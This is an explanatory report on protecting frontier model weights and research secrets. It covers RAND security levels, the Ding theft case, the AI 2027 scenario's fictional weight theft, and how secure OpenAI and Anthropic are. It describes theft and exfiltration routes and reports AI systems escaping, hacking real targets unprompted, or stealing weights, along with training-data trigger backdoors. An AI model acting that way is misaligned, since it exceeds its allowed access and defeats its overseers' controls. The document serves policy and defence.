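| ISL1 | Two-step login, encrypted disks, software that detects intruders | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, managed phones, exit procedures for departing staff | Little |
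| ISL3 | Secrecy labels, separate project groups with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements, screening of new hires, monitoring of unusual behaviour, no personal devices or USB drives | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Computers cut off from the internet, two people required to open the most sensitive files, shielded rooms, reporting of personal relationships, review of social media posts | Severe: strict rules on foreign travel, and remote work only from approved places |
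| ISL5 | Government-style vetting, isolated buildings, separate suppliers for different projects | Extreme: no remote work, travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that nobody knows all of them. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. At ISL3 the company keeps a list of each group's members, and at ISL4 encryption and the computers' operating systems keep the groups' files apart, even from privileged users. A spy who got a job at the company would then learn only one group's secrets. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. This is awkward for AI research, because a researcher often has to combine ideas about data, network design and training.

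ISL3 would have made Ding's thefts harder. It includes controls on copying and pasting, which his method depended on, and monitoring that might have connected his unusual uploads with his long stays in China. But his job required access to many of the files, and technical controls could not have stopped him from remembering what he learned from them.

ISL4 and ISL5 would change what it is like to work at an AI company. Some measures, especially vetting and shielded buildings, take years to prepare and may require the government's help. At ISL5 the rules apply even when they delay repairs to broken systems. The experts generally agreed about the measures at ISL1 and ISL2, but not about the higher levels. Those with a background in intelligence mostly thought shielded rooms and similar physical measures were essential against hostile states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that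 they were worth the money. RAND doesn't say which level a company should choose, but notes that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second.

OpenAI already uses a form of compartmentalisation. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that employees who worked on o1, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that colleagues belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared areas of the office. Such limits are only partial across the industry. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee at a leading company learns more than half of the information that its chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks.

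### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research, and used a 10 percent slowdown as an example. He thought no company would accept the slowdown alone, because its American competitors would overtake it, but that the country would benefit if every company did. He argued that America would be better off inventing methods at 90 percent of the usual speed and keeping them secret than inventing them at full speed and having China steal them all immediately.

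This compares perfect security with no security. A more realistic estimate can use the same illustrative growth rates. If security slows work on methods by 10 percent, the frontier loses about half a month of progress each year. If it also puts China's methods five months further behind, the American lead grows by 2.2 months. That gain occurs only once, while the lost progress accumulates every year, so the gain would be gone after about four years. With a 30 percent slowdown, it would be gone in less than 18 months.

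The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of secrecy, because slower American research would also slow any Chinese companies that rely on American ideas. Still, a moderate slowdown is worthwhile only if the protected methods would otherwise have reached China much sooner. Aschenbrenner also argued that companies should tighten security gradually, because the government will eventually demand it and a sudden crackdown would disrupt research more.

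Strict rules would also drive away some researchers, because people with rare skills can choose their employer and many would not accept travel restrictions or life on a guarded campus. Some of those who left would take what they knew to competitors, including Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had emailed nearly every author on Google's Gemini paper offering senior jobs. Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent was an ordinary job change and involved no theft.

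Foreign-born researchers would bear much of the burden. The American government generally grants security clearances only to citizens, so a company applying the same standard to its most sensitive work would exclude many of its Chinese employees. RAND allows for equivalent private vetting, which could avoid a blanket exclusion. Ding's case shows how easily nationality can arouse suspicion. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, but he later rejected Ding's claim that they had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

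Most of the leading Chinese-born researchers in the United States have stayed there, and their work contributes to the American lead. If companies treat them as likely spies, more may return to China. They would take the tacit knowledge that documents like Ding's leave out, so poorly targeted security measures could help Chinese developers more than a theft would.

Finally, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Buck and Anders say that outside researchers know very little about how companies train their models' character, or whether training encourages models to write misleading reasoning. Stricter rules on publications and conversations would leave them knowing even less. A company can limit this problem by publishing its safety methods while guarding the ones that save compute, although the two sometimes overlap. It can also give regulators information that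 it keeps from the public. A California law, SB 53, requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

### Which secrets last

A company can't hide that a new approach works once it sells a product based on it. Simple ideas that many researchers are already testing don't stay secret for long either, as happened with the Chinchilla rule. Protecting either is mainly useful before release, and ISL2 or ISL3 should usually be enough for those few months.

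Large bodies of engineering work stay secret longer than simple ideas. A complete training system combines a great deal of code with carefully chosen data and hundreds of small decisions that interact, and knowing that it exists doesn't help a rival build it. It is also easier to protect, because nobody can memorise all of it and a thief has to copy many files. ISL3 measures against copying therefore seem worthwhile here, especially as they leave researchers most of their freedom.

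Knowledge of what doesn't work can also stay secret for a long time, because failed experiments leave no trace in a finished product. In Aschenbrenner's example from the Second World War, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist got a wrong result for graphite and had no American figures to check it against, so the German programme chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb project.

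AI companies have similar knowledge. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not bring enormous gains. A rival that didn't know this might have used a lot of scarce compute to find out. But an employee could reveal such a conclusion in one sentence, so the company has to rely more on its employees' discretion than on computer security.

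Aschenbrenner compares AI companies to trading firms such as Jane Street, whose staff could give away their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation but rarely do. Trading firms don't sell a product that competitors can query millions of times, so the comparison fits best when an AI company uses a method only internally, for example to automate its own research. Buck and Anders expect this to become more common if one company gets well ahead and no longer needs to release its best models quickly. A method like that could stay secret for much longer than o1 did and be worth much more, which might justify ISL4 for the few dozen people who know how it works. But the company would have to start preparing the buildings and vetting years before knowing whether it would find such a method.

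## The theft of weights in the AI 2027 scenario

Ding took documents, whereas a spy who took a leading model's weights would have a working model. The best-known account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which China steals the best American model in February 2027. China has also been stealing American methods for years in the story, but it never takes the lead because it has too few chips. If that is realistic, guarding weights may matter less than restricting chips. Much depends on what the thief wants the model for, since some uses take a few dozen chips and others take millions.

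### The story

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into one project under DeepCent's leadership. Chinese intelligence agencies expect to get only one chance to steal weights, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they might not be able to steal.

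In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies wait for a stronger model before stealing weights from OpenBrain, the leading US AI company. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. OpenBrain doesn't release the model, partly because it might be able to escape and copy itself. In February, Chinese hackers use an insider's access to copy Agent-2's weights in many small pieces in under two hours. Software that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the unusual traffic too late to stop them. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, but they do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

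DeepCent has about half OpenBrain's processing power, spread over several kinds of chip that don't work well together. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, getting them to work together is a good task for Agent-2, and within about a month DeepCent's chips run almost as efficiently as OpenBrain's. But OpenBrain completes Agent-3 in March, and by August DeepCent is two months behind and advancing at half OpenBrain's pace. OpenBrain has also closed most of the fast connections out of its data centers, so copying Agent-3 in the same way would take more than three months. DeepCent has to train its own models from then on.

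In the scenario, algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal than weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) assumes that a month's most valuable insights fit into 10 kilobytes of text and that a spy needs only one of them. A model's weights take up about 2 terabytes. Dean puts the ratio at about a million, but these figures give 200 million. About 1,000 employees at a leading company also know the insights well enough to repeat many of them from memory.

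### Why the thief stays behind

DeepCent ends up further behind OpenBrain in methods than it was before the theft, even though China's lag falls from six months to two, because progress accelerates. OpenBrain's models speed up its work on methods 1.5-fold in early 2026, tenfold by June 2027 and 25-fold by August. The two-month lag in August therefore amounts to 20 to 50 months of progress at the ordinary human pace, while the six-month lag before the theft amounted to only 9 to 18.

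In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project defended this outcome against readers who thought the scenario underrated China. The group expects China to stay three to six months behind through 2028 even if it steals both weights and methods. The Chinese project would have about 10 percent of the world's advanced compute, and the leading American company 15 to 20 percent. In the group's model of AI research, even having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best in the field, speeds up progress only 25-fold, because they share the same chips.

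*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its conclusion follows closely from its assumptions. DeepCent has half the compute and moves at half the speed mainly because the forecasters believe that compute limits research. They warn that their predictions become much less certain after 2026. In a later story from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2, but that only shows that the group still finds the theft plausible.

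Some of the scenario's assumptions can already be checked against events. In the scenario, OpenBrain draws 6 gigawatts in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of this year. The scenario was less accurate about China, whose companies have not pooled their chips. A Chinese developer that stole a model today would have far less than half the compute of a leading American company, so it would have more trouble using the model than DeepCent does in the scenario.

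### How many copies a thief could run

The following figures are illustrative. A model with 3 trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, fills 3 terabytes at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, so holding one copy takes at least 22 chips (3,000 / 141 = 21.3). In practice it takes more, because every conversation also uses memory. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3.

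One copy of the file can serve many users at once. To write a token, the chips have to read the weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Once the weights are read, the chips can calculate the next token for hundreds of conversations in almost no extra time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that, for a one-trillion-weight model on a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, total output rises with the number of users up to about 870, when arithmetic becomes the limit. The useful measure is therefore how many tokens the chips can write, not just how many copies of the file they can hold.

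vLLM, a project that develops inference software, reports 2,200 tokens a second per H200 for DeepSeek's models. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 when each user receives 50 tokens a second, but this apparently includes input tokens. There were eight input tokens for each output token, so the chip generated about 109 output tokens a second. A model with 3 trillion weights is about 4.5 times as large as R1. If it is slower by the same factor, each chip will generate between 24 and 490 tokens a second. The table assumes 100.

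It also assumes that a full-time AI worker uses 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day. This range comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which found that GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and multiplied that by eight to get a workday.

| | 10,000 H200s | 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the file, at 22 chips each | 454 | 4,545 |
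| Copies of the file, at 64 chips each | 156 | 1,562 |
| Tokens written per second | 1 million | 10 million |
| Conversations at once, at 50 tokens a second each | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Full-time AI workers | 11,000 to 108,000 | 108,000 to 1.1 million |

Epoch AI itself estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers in late 2025 on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. At the same ratio, 10,000 H100s would run about 150,000 workers, somewhat above the range in the table. Epoch AI's range for the OpenAI estimate is very wide, from 400,000 to 300 million workers.

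The thief's results could differ greatly from the table. Agents often work with long documents or large programs, and Epoch AI calculates that increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts output 40-fold. The H200 may also be too slow to run such a large model comfortably. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* covers 35 setups but lists no result at 30 tokens a second per user or faster. Newer chips would do far better. Epoch AI estimates that the 72-chip rack produces 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip. If a model three times as large ran at a third of that speed, each chip would still produce more than 18 times as many tokens as the table assumes. Part of that difference comes from storing each weight in half a byte and other shortcuts. A thief who can rent the latest chips abroad is therefore much better placed than one with the same number of older chips.

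### Uses that need few copies

A single copy of a model is enough to find out what it can do, and enough to be dangerous. Renting 64 H200 chips costs about $130 an hour at the retail price of $2.05 per chip-hour listed by SemiAnalysis, which a criminal group could afford.

Using a stolen model as a teacher takes little more compute. On the assumptions above, 64 chips would generate 6,400 tokens a second. In a week, they would produce 4 billion tokens, about what it takes to distill R1, at a cost of about $23,000. With 10,000 chips, a thief could produce as much text in two weeks as Alibaba's campaign may have collected from Claude in three months (over a trillion tokens). The text would also be better training material, since the thief could record the model's hidden reasoning and token probabilities.

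Finding software flaws takes more copies, but still not many. American officials in *AI 2027* are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, because thousands of copies could search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. About 1,000 chips could support 2,000 conversations at a time. In his April 2026 testimony, Lohn noted that AI companies also hold lists of thousands of flaws that their models have found and nobody has yet fixed. Anthropic had not released its full list because it couldn't keep up with the volume. A thief who stole such a list could start writing attacks without running the stolen model.

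### Uses that need many

Automating AI research takes far more chips than giving engineers an AI assistant. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that in the first quarter of 2027, the leading company will run its AI researchers on the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, or 6 percent of its compute. Another 14 percent goes to the experiments those researchers design, rising to 35 percent by the end of the year. A thief with 100,000 chips could run a quarter as many AI researchers but would have no chips left for their experiments, though the stolen model would still give its best engineers a better assistant.

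A national economy would need even more. With all its AI compute, equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s, China could run 5 to 50 million AI workers on the stolen model, assuming each chip performed like the H200s above. China has more than 700 million human workers. It would also have to stop training models and shut down its other AI services. Heim's argument that total capacity matters more than the best single model is strongest here, because stealing a better model wouldn't give China more chips.

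Lohn's account of China's motives is another reason to think it would use a stolen model for narrower purposes. He argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while China tries to spread cheap, adequate models as widely as possible. Its government blocks American AI services and worries about depending on technology that a foreign power could cut off. It may also fear hidden instructions in foreign models, because American researchers have shown that just 250 documents in the training data can plant a trigger that changes a model's behavior. A government with these concerns would hesitate to run its economy on a stolen copy of Claude, but it could use one for hacking or to teach Chinese models with much less risk.

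### What protection denies a thief

The strongest reason to guard model weights is that they give a thief the results of training it could not do itself. *AI 2027* assumes that training Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running as efficiently as DeepSeek's would need about 18 years to do that, but it could run the stolen model as soon as it was installed. In his ChinaTalk interview, Heim called stolen weights a "shortcut" around the need for training chips and said that such leaks undermine American export controls.

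Theft also becomes better value as training gets more expensive. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's nuclear program, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and that training runs would soon cost more. A state could then spend a billion dollars on stealing a model and still save money.

Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. A company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but only while the model runs on computers it controls. In the scenario, an outside evaluator trains a smaller version of Agent-3 on public data about biological weapons, and the altered model gives amateurs detailed instructions for making one. The version offered to the public resists attempts to get such help, so terrorists can't do much with it unless they obtain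 the weights. They would need only one copy, so a compute lead offers no protection against this danger.

Theft is the only way to get a copy of a model that its developer withholds from the public, such as Claude Mythos. Lohn says China had little reason to steal AI models until recently, but that this is changing because the best models now give their users an advantage in hacking. Anthropic has given some defenders early access to Mythos so they can fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. If an attacker stole Mythos during that period, the defenders would lose their head start.

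### How fast stolen weights age

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces Agent-2 within weeks of the theft. OpenBrain had also been updating Agent-2 every day, but the stolen copy does not change unless DeepCent trains it further.

A stolen model is useful to the thief as long as it beats the thief's own best model. Suppose a developer is six months behind and steals the leader's newest model. If its own work continues as before, it will build an equally good model in six months, after which the stolen one adds little. It will then be about six months behind again, unless what it learned from the stolen model has narrowed the gap.

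Better training methods make a stolen model easier to reproduce, even if the rival's compute does not grow. If the compute required halves every eight months, the rate RAND cites, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched with half as many after eight months and an eighth as many after two years. Open-weight models, which trail the frontier by about three months on one measure and by more on others, further shorten the period in which a stolen model gives an advantage, even for thieves who could never train a model themselves.

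Heim concludes from this that governments can't permanently deny a rival any particular capability, because each one keeps getting cheaper. But a delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, or if a war or crisis occurs during that time.

### What protection costs

Brundage's essay answers people he calls "security doomers", who think that protecting AI from the most capable states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth trying. He takes their argument seriously. If fewer employees can use the weights, some will find it harder to contribute, and if a company divides up its secrets, fewer people will work on each problem. No company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved the speed of its research, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, would soon lose its lead even if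 nothing was stolen.

Brundage nonetheless concludes that weights are worth protecting. They are very large files, and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly, even among a company's researchers. A data center could therefore let users send questions and receive answers through closely monitored channels, while making it very slow to copy the weights out. He compares this to how organizations handle the secret keys used in internet encryption, which are in constant use but almost never leave a secure device. He wants governments to help pay for the technology so that each company doesn't have to develop it alone.

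He is much less hopeful about algorithmic secrets, which an employee can pass on in a sentence or two, and thinks protecting most of them would be too burdensome. His warnings about slower research therefore apply mainly to rules that restrict people and conversations. Securing model weights, which can be kept in one large file, should be less of a burden, at least once the technology exists. In 2025, however, the chip features meant to keep weights encrypted during use did not yet work for the largest models.

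### Could security make things worse?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security might be harmful because it makes racing more rewarding. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. Each improvement in security moves the world closer to one where theft is impossible. The first company or country to build artificial general intelligence could then dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a strong reason to hurry.

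The post itself notes that several governments could probably steal from the leading companies already, so by this reasoning investors should be refusing to pay for expensive models. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Part of the reason is that a foreign intelligence agency can't easily sell a stolen model to OpenAI's customers and may not have the chips to serve them, and the model will soon be out of date. Companies can therefore profit from a model even if a rival state has a copy, and better security would not change their incentives much.

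The argument is more convincing for governments than for companies, and more convincing if a lead might become permanent. In *AI 2027*, once a second theft looks difficult, the moderates in Beijing propose trying harder to steal the weights, perhaps by physically entering a data center. The hawks propose action against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. A country that believes it can copy the leader's model has less reason to attack Taiwan's chip factories. But the theft in February brings the two countries closer to war, so leaving weights unprotected is not obviously safer.

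*Hot Take* also does not consider misuse, and acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about it. Terrorists with a stolen model would be dangerous whether or not the theft discouraged investment.

### When a compute lead makes theft more valuable

The AI Futures Project infers that a country with a large compute lead can survive the theft of its weights, because the thief can run fewer copies of the model. But a larger lead also makes the theft more tempting, because the stolen model is further ahead of anything the thief could build.

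To compare the two effects, suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the thief, both know the same methods, and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in earlier examples. The thief's own models then trail the leader's by log R / log 12 years, which is also how long a newly stolen model stays better than the thief's own. If the leader's chips could run a million copies of the model, the thief's could run a million divided by R. Multiplying the number of copies by the time gives the total work the thief can get from the stolen model before its own models catch up.

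| Leader's advantage in compute | Time the stolen model stays better | Copies the thief can run | Total work, in copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 500,000 | 139,000 |
| 3-fold | 5 months | 333,000 | 147,000 |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 100,000 | 93,000 |
| 30-fold | 16 months | 33,000 | 46,000 |

The total is proportional to log R / R, which is highest when the advantage, R, is about 2.7. Above that, the loss of copies outweighs the extra time. Most estimates of the American advantage are around tenfold or higher, so tighter chip controls should make theft less useful to a thief who wants to run a model on a large scale.

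The opposite is true for uses that need few copies. Any number of copies in the table is enough for a thief to find software flaws or teach another model, and the thief gains more the longer the stolen model stays ahead. Going from a threefold to a 30-fold advantage would triple that time. If chip controls widen the gap, they therefore make it more important to secure weights against spies and hackers.

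The real gaps are shorter than the table suggests, because Chinese companies also learn from American models' outputs. Compute is also becoming less of a limit on how many copies of a model can run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The same compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Some of this gain comes from chips with faster memory, which China has trouble obtaining.

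### If the stolen model can do AI research

The calculation above assumes that a stolen model doesn't speed up the thief's own progress, but a model that automates AI research would. Suppose it triples research speed, as Agent-2 does, and that research speed is otherwise proportional to compute. In one month, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in three months at its old pace. On the same scale, a thief with half the compute makes 1.5 months of progress with the stolen model and half a month without it. The thief therefore falls a further 1.5 months behind instead of 2.5, which is 40 percent less.

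With a tenth of the compute, the thief makes 0.3 months of progress with the stolen model and 0.1 without it. It therefore falls behind by 2.7 months instead of 2.9, a reduction of only 7 percent. The AI Futures Project's claim that compute outweighs theft is more convincing for today's divided Chinese companies than for the centralized project in its story, because stolen weights would be much more useful to China if it pooled its chips.

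The result also depends on how much researchers need chips for experiments, which economists haven't settled. If they needed few chips, the thief's main disadvantage would be having fewer AI researchers, and adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in researchers gives a 25-fold increase in speed. If the relationship has the same shape throughout, a developer with a tenth as many AI researchers would work at about a third of the leader's speed instead of a tenth, so a large compute lead would offer much less protection.

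The number of thefts may matter even more. DeepCent falls behind again partly because it gets only one model. If it could steal each new one, it would never be more than a few weeks behind the best American model, however few chips it had for training. OpenBrain prevents this by slowing the traffic out of its data centers, which works well while Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes. But AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects better methods to shrink the leading model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion by the end of 2027. A thief could copy a file one-fifth the size over the same connection in under three weeks.

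## How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights

In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain prevents a second theft by slowing the traffic out of its data centers. Anthropic introduced a similar defense in May 2025, but on 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both remained vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Stronger defenses have at least been proposed, but they take years to build and make it harder for researchers to use the models.

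### What each level requires

The newspaper's ratings use the five levels that RAND set out in 2024, after interviewing about 30 experts in security and AI. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Besides hacking, a thief could bribe an employee, get a spy hired, tamper with equipment before delivery, or break into the building.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers |
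|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, access logs, standard cloud security | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Top criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, constant monitoring, staged attacks by elite testers | 2 |
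| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states, which can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even during use, no personal devices near the machines | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that those states put first | A network almost without outside connections, protection equal to that for top-secret material, only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

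Independent layers are defenses that don't fail together, so an attacker who gets past one by surprise still has to defeat the others. RAND asks for more of them at the higher levels because states collect zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. At SL4, RAND also doesn't trust ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the company has to build the restrictions into special hardware and may have to design its data centers differently. This makes SL4 far less convenient for a company than SL3.

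Good defenses in one area don't make up for weak ones in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by a dishonest employee, or from a forgotten second copy on a less secure server. Some attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

A company can also drop a level while its defences stay the same, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. In 2024, large stocks of zero-days (previously unknown flaws) set states apart from criminals. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a zero-day, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A criminal group with a comparable model might build its own stock of zero-days.

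### Why a large file helps the defender

Suppose a model's weights fill 3 terabytes, and the company caps the traffic leaving the secure part of its data center at 1 megabyte a second. Copying the weights out would take about 35 days, compared with less than seven hours over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit a second. The cap does little to protect know-how, which takes up far less space.

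Anthropic's limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights, which gives the company time to notice. They also let its security systems block traffic when unusual volumes suggest that someone is copying a model. Anthropic called the limits preliminary when it introduced them, and hoped eventually to set them so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out undetected. The limits are among more than 100 controls, which also require two people to authorize access to the weights and allow only approved programs to run on employees' computers.

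A cap is harder to set when the company sells the model's answers, since those have to leave the data center. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so if 10,000 chips each write 100 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, the answers total 4 megabytes a second. Someone who could disguise the weights as answers and use that whole channel would have all 3 terabytes in under nine days. With 100,000 chips, it would take 21 hours. A large service therefore needs to check what its outgoing traffic contains as well as how much there is.

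This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail and seriously hamper legitimate use. Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. If it works at scale, it should make stolen data much harder to disguise as ordinary answers.

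A limit on network traffic does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, since a single one can hold 3 terabytes. RAND's measures therefore include searching the premises for unauthorized devices at SL3 and keeping devices away from the machines at SL4. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would also cut the time needed to send the weights out under the limit from 35 days to 17.

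### Level 3 or just below

Two people familiar with the assessments told the *Financial Times* that both companies stood at or slightly below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security practices, said neither fully reached it. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen said stopping a state like China would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near the models. She thought they would need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government to do this.

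Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". RAND had consulted her for its 2024 report.

Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights but that countering advanced state hackers would take more money and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was a main priority and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI's reply is consistent with the SL3 rating, since SL3 requires two layers.

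The rating comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify it, according to the agency's story in Daily Sabah. Two competent assessors could also reasonably give the same company different levels, because RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance and said they were not a formal standard.

For Anthropic, though, the finding agrees with what the company has said about itself. Its 2025 controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and it said then that it still had to improve its defenses against skilled insiders. SL3 covers insiders, so that gap could explain a rating just below it. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, gave a similar estimate for the industry in her talk *Security*. She thought most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. OpenAI has published less that would help outsiders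 judge its rating.

### Anthropic's admission and its roadmap

Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, according to Gupta. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August.

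Much of the concern was about models that can hack. rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report, attributes changes throughout it, including in the appendix on weight security, to this problem. It names a British government test as the immediate cause. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, AI models with internet access acted against real targets without being instructed to. A company whose models behave like this has to consider that they might steal weights or help someone else steal them. Anthropic now plans to keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI".

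Anthropic's view of stronger protection changed during 2026, according to its public security roadmap. In April the company began work on a mock research environment with extreme security. In May it postponed the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

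By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main systems and ways of working under such conditions. It had also listed the controls it would need, begun using them, and planned to run models for inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic was evidently too doubtful in May, at least about inference.

The prototypes are better evidence about convenience than about security. Most of the effort went into running real work in the isolated environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and Anthropic put off adding physical protections to match. The roadmap doesn't give the size of that reduction, which would be very useful to anyone deciding whether SL4 is worthwhile.

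Anthropic's main target is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It keeps parts of its security roadmap secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the list is. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the company will have its most valuable model several months before the deadline for these improvements.

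### A training run moved from November to January

According to the Israeli news site ynet, the *Financial Times* report also included a statement from Anthropic that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Four days earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had presented the company's recent measures as first steps toward rules he wants for the whole industry. The delay is well supported. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January to improve both the security of its weights and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

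Anthropic has set up highly restricted groups of computers for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing other companies' software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Dozens of technical employees have already moved to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others are following, although some of them will work on alignment or monitoring rather than protecting weights.

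The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret. Amodei called it typical of what AI is now finding across the industry, and many of the issues may have been minor. But with so many flaws, some were probably serious, and a state could have found those first.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. It adds that the delay was already public, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had told investors that the company was postponing a training run "for more than a month" to protect its weights. The blogger still believes that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could confirm the dates, if their agreement with the company lets them.

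### What thieves are known to have taken

No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. The models were Meta's first Llama, in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in early 2024. Both seem to have been leaked by outsiders to whom the developer had given a copy.

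Other cases involve different secrets, such as the documents Linwei Ding took from Google. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, which advises the American government, reported hearing of an attack on a leading technology company's AI data center in which attackers stole intellectual property. TIME's account of the report doesn't name the company or say whether the stolen material included weights. A former OpenAI researcher also told Gladstone about two weaknesses that could have let a state steal models. Staff had reported one internally, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI said the claims appeared to be out of date.

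This short list is only weak evidence that weights are safe. According to RAND, the most advanced intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and national security experts said that most of the top state operations they know about never become public. American intelligence agencies and other organizations with more experience of spies than any AI company have suffered serious breaches. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to hide its use, since exposure would lead the developer to fix the weakness it had exploited.

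Lohn argues that China had little reason to steal models until recently, so even if the record is complete, it may be a poor guide to the next few years.

### What the government has required

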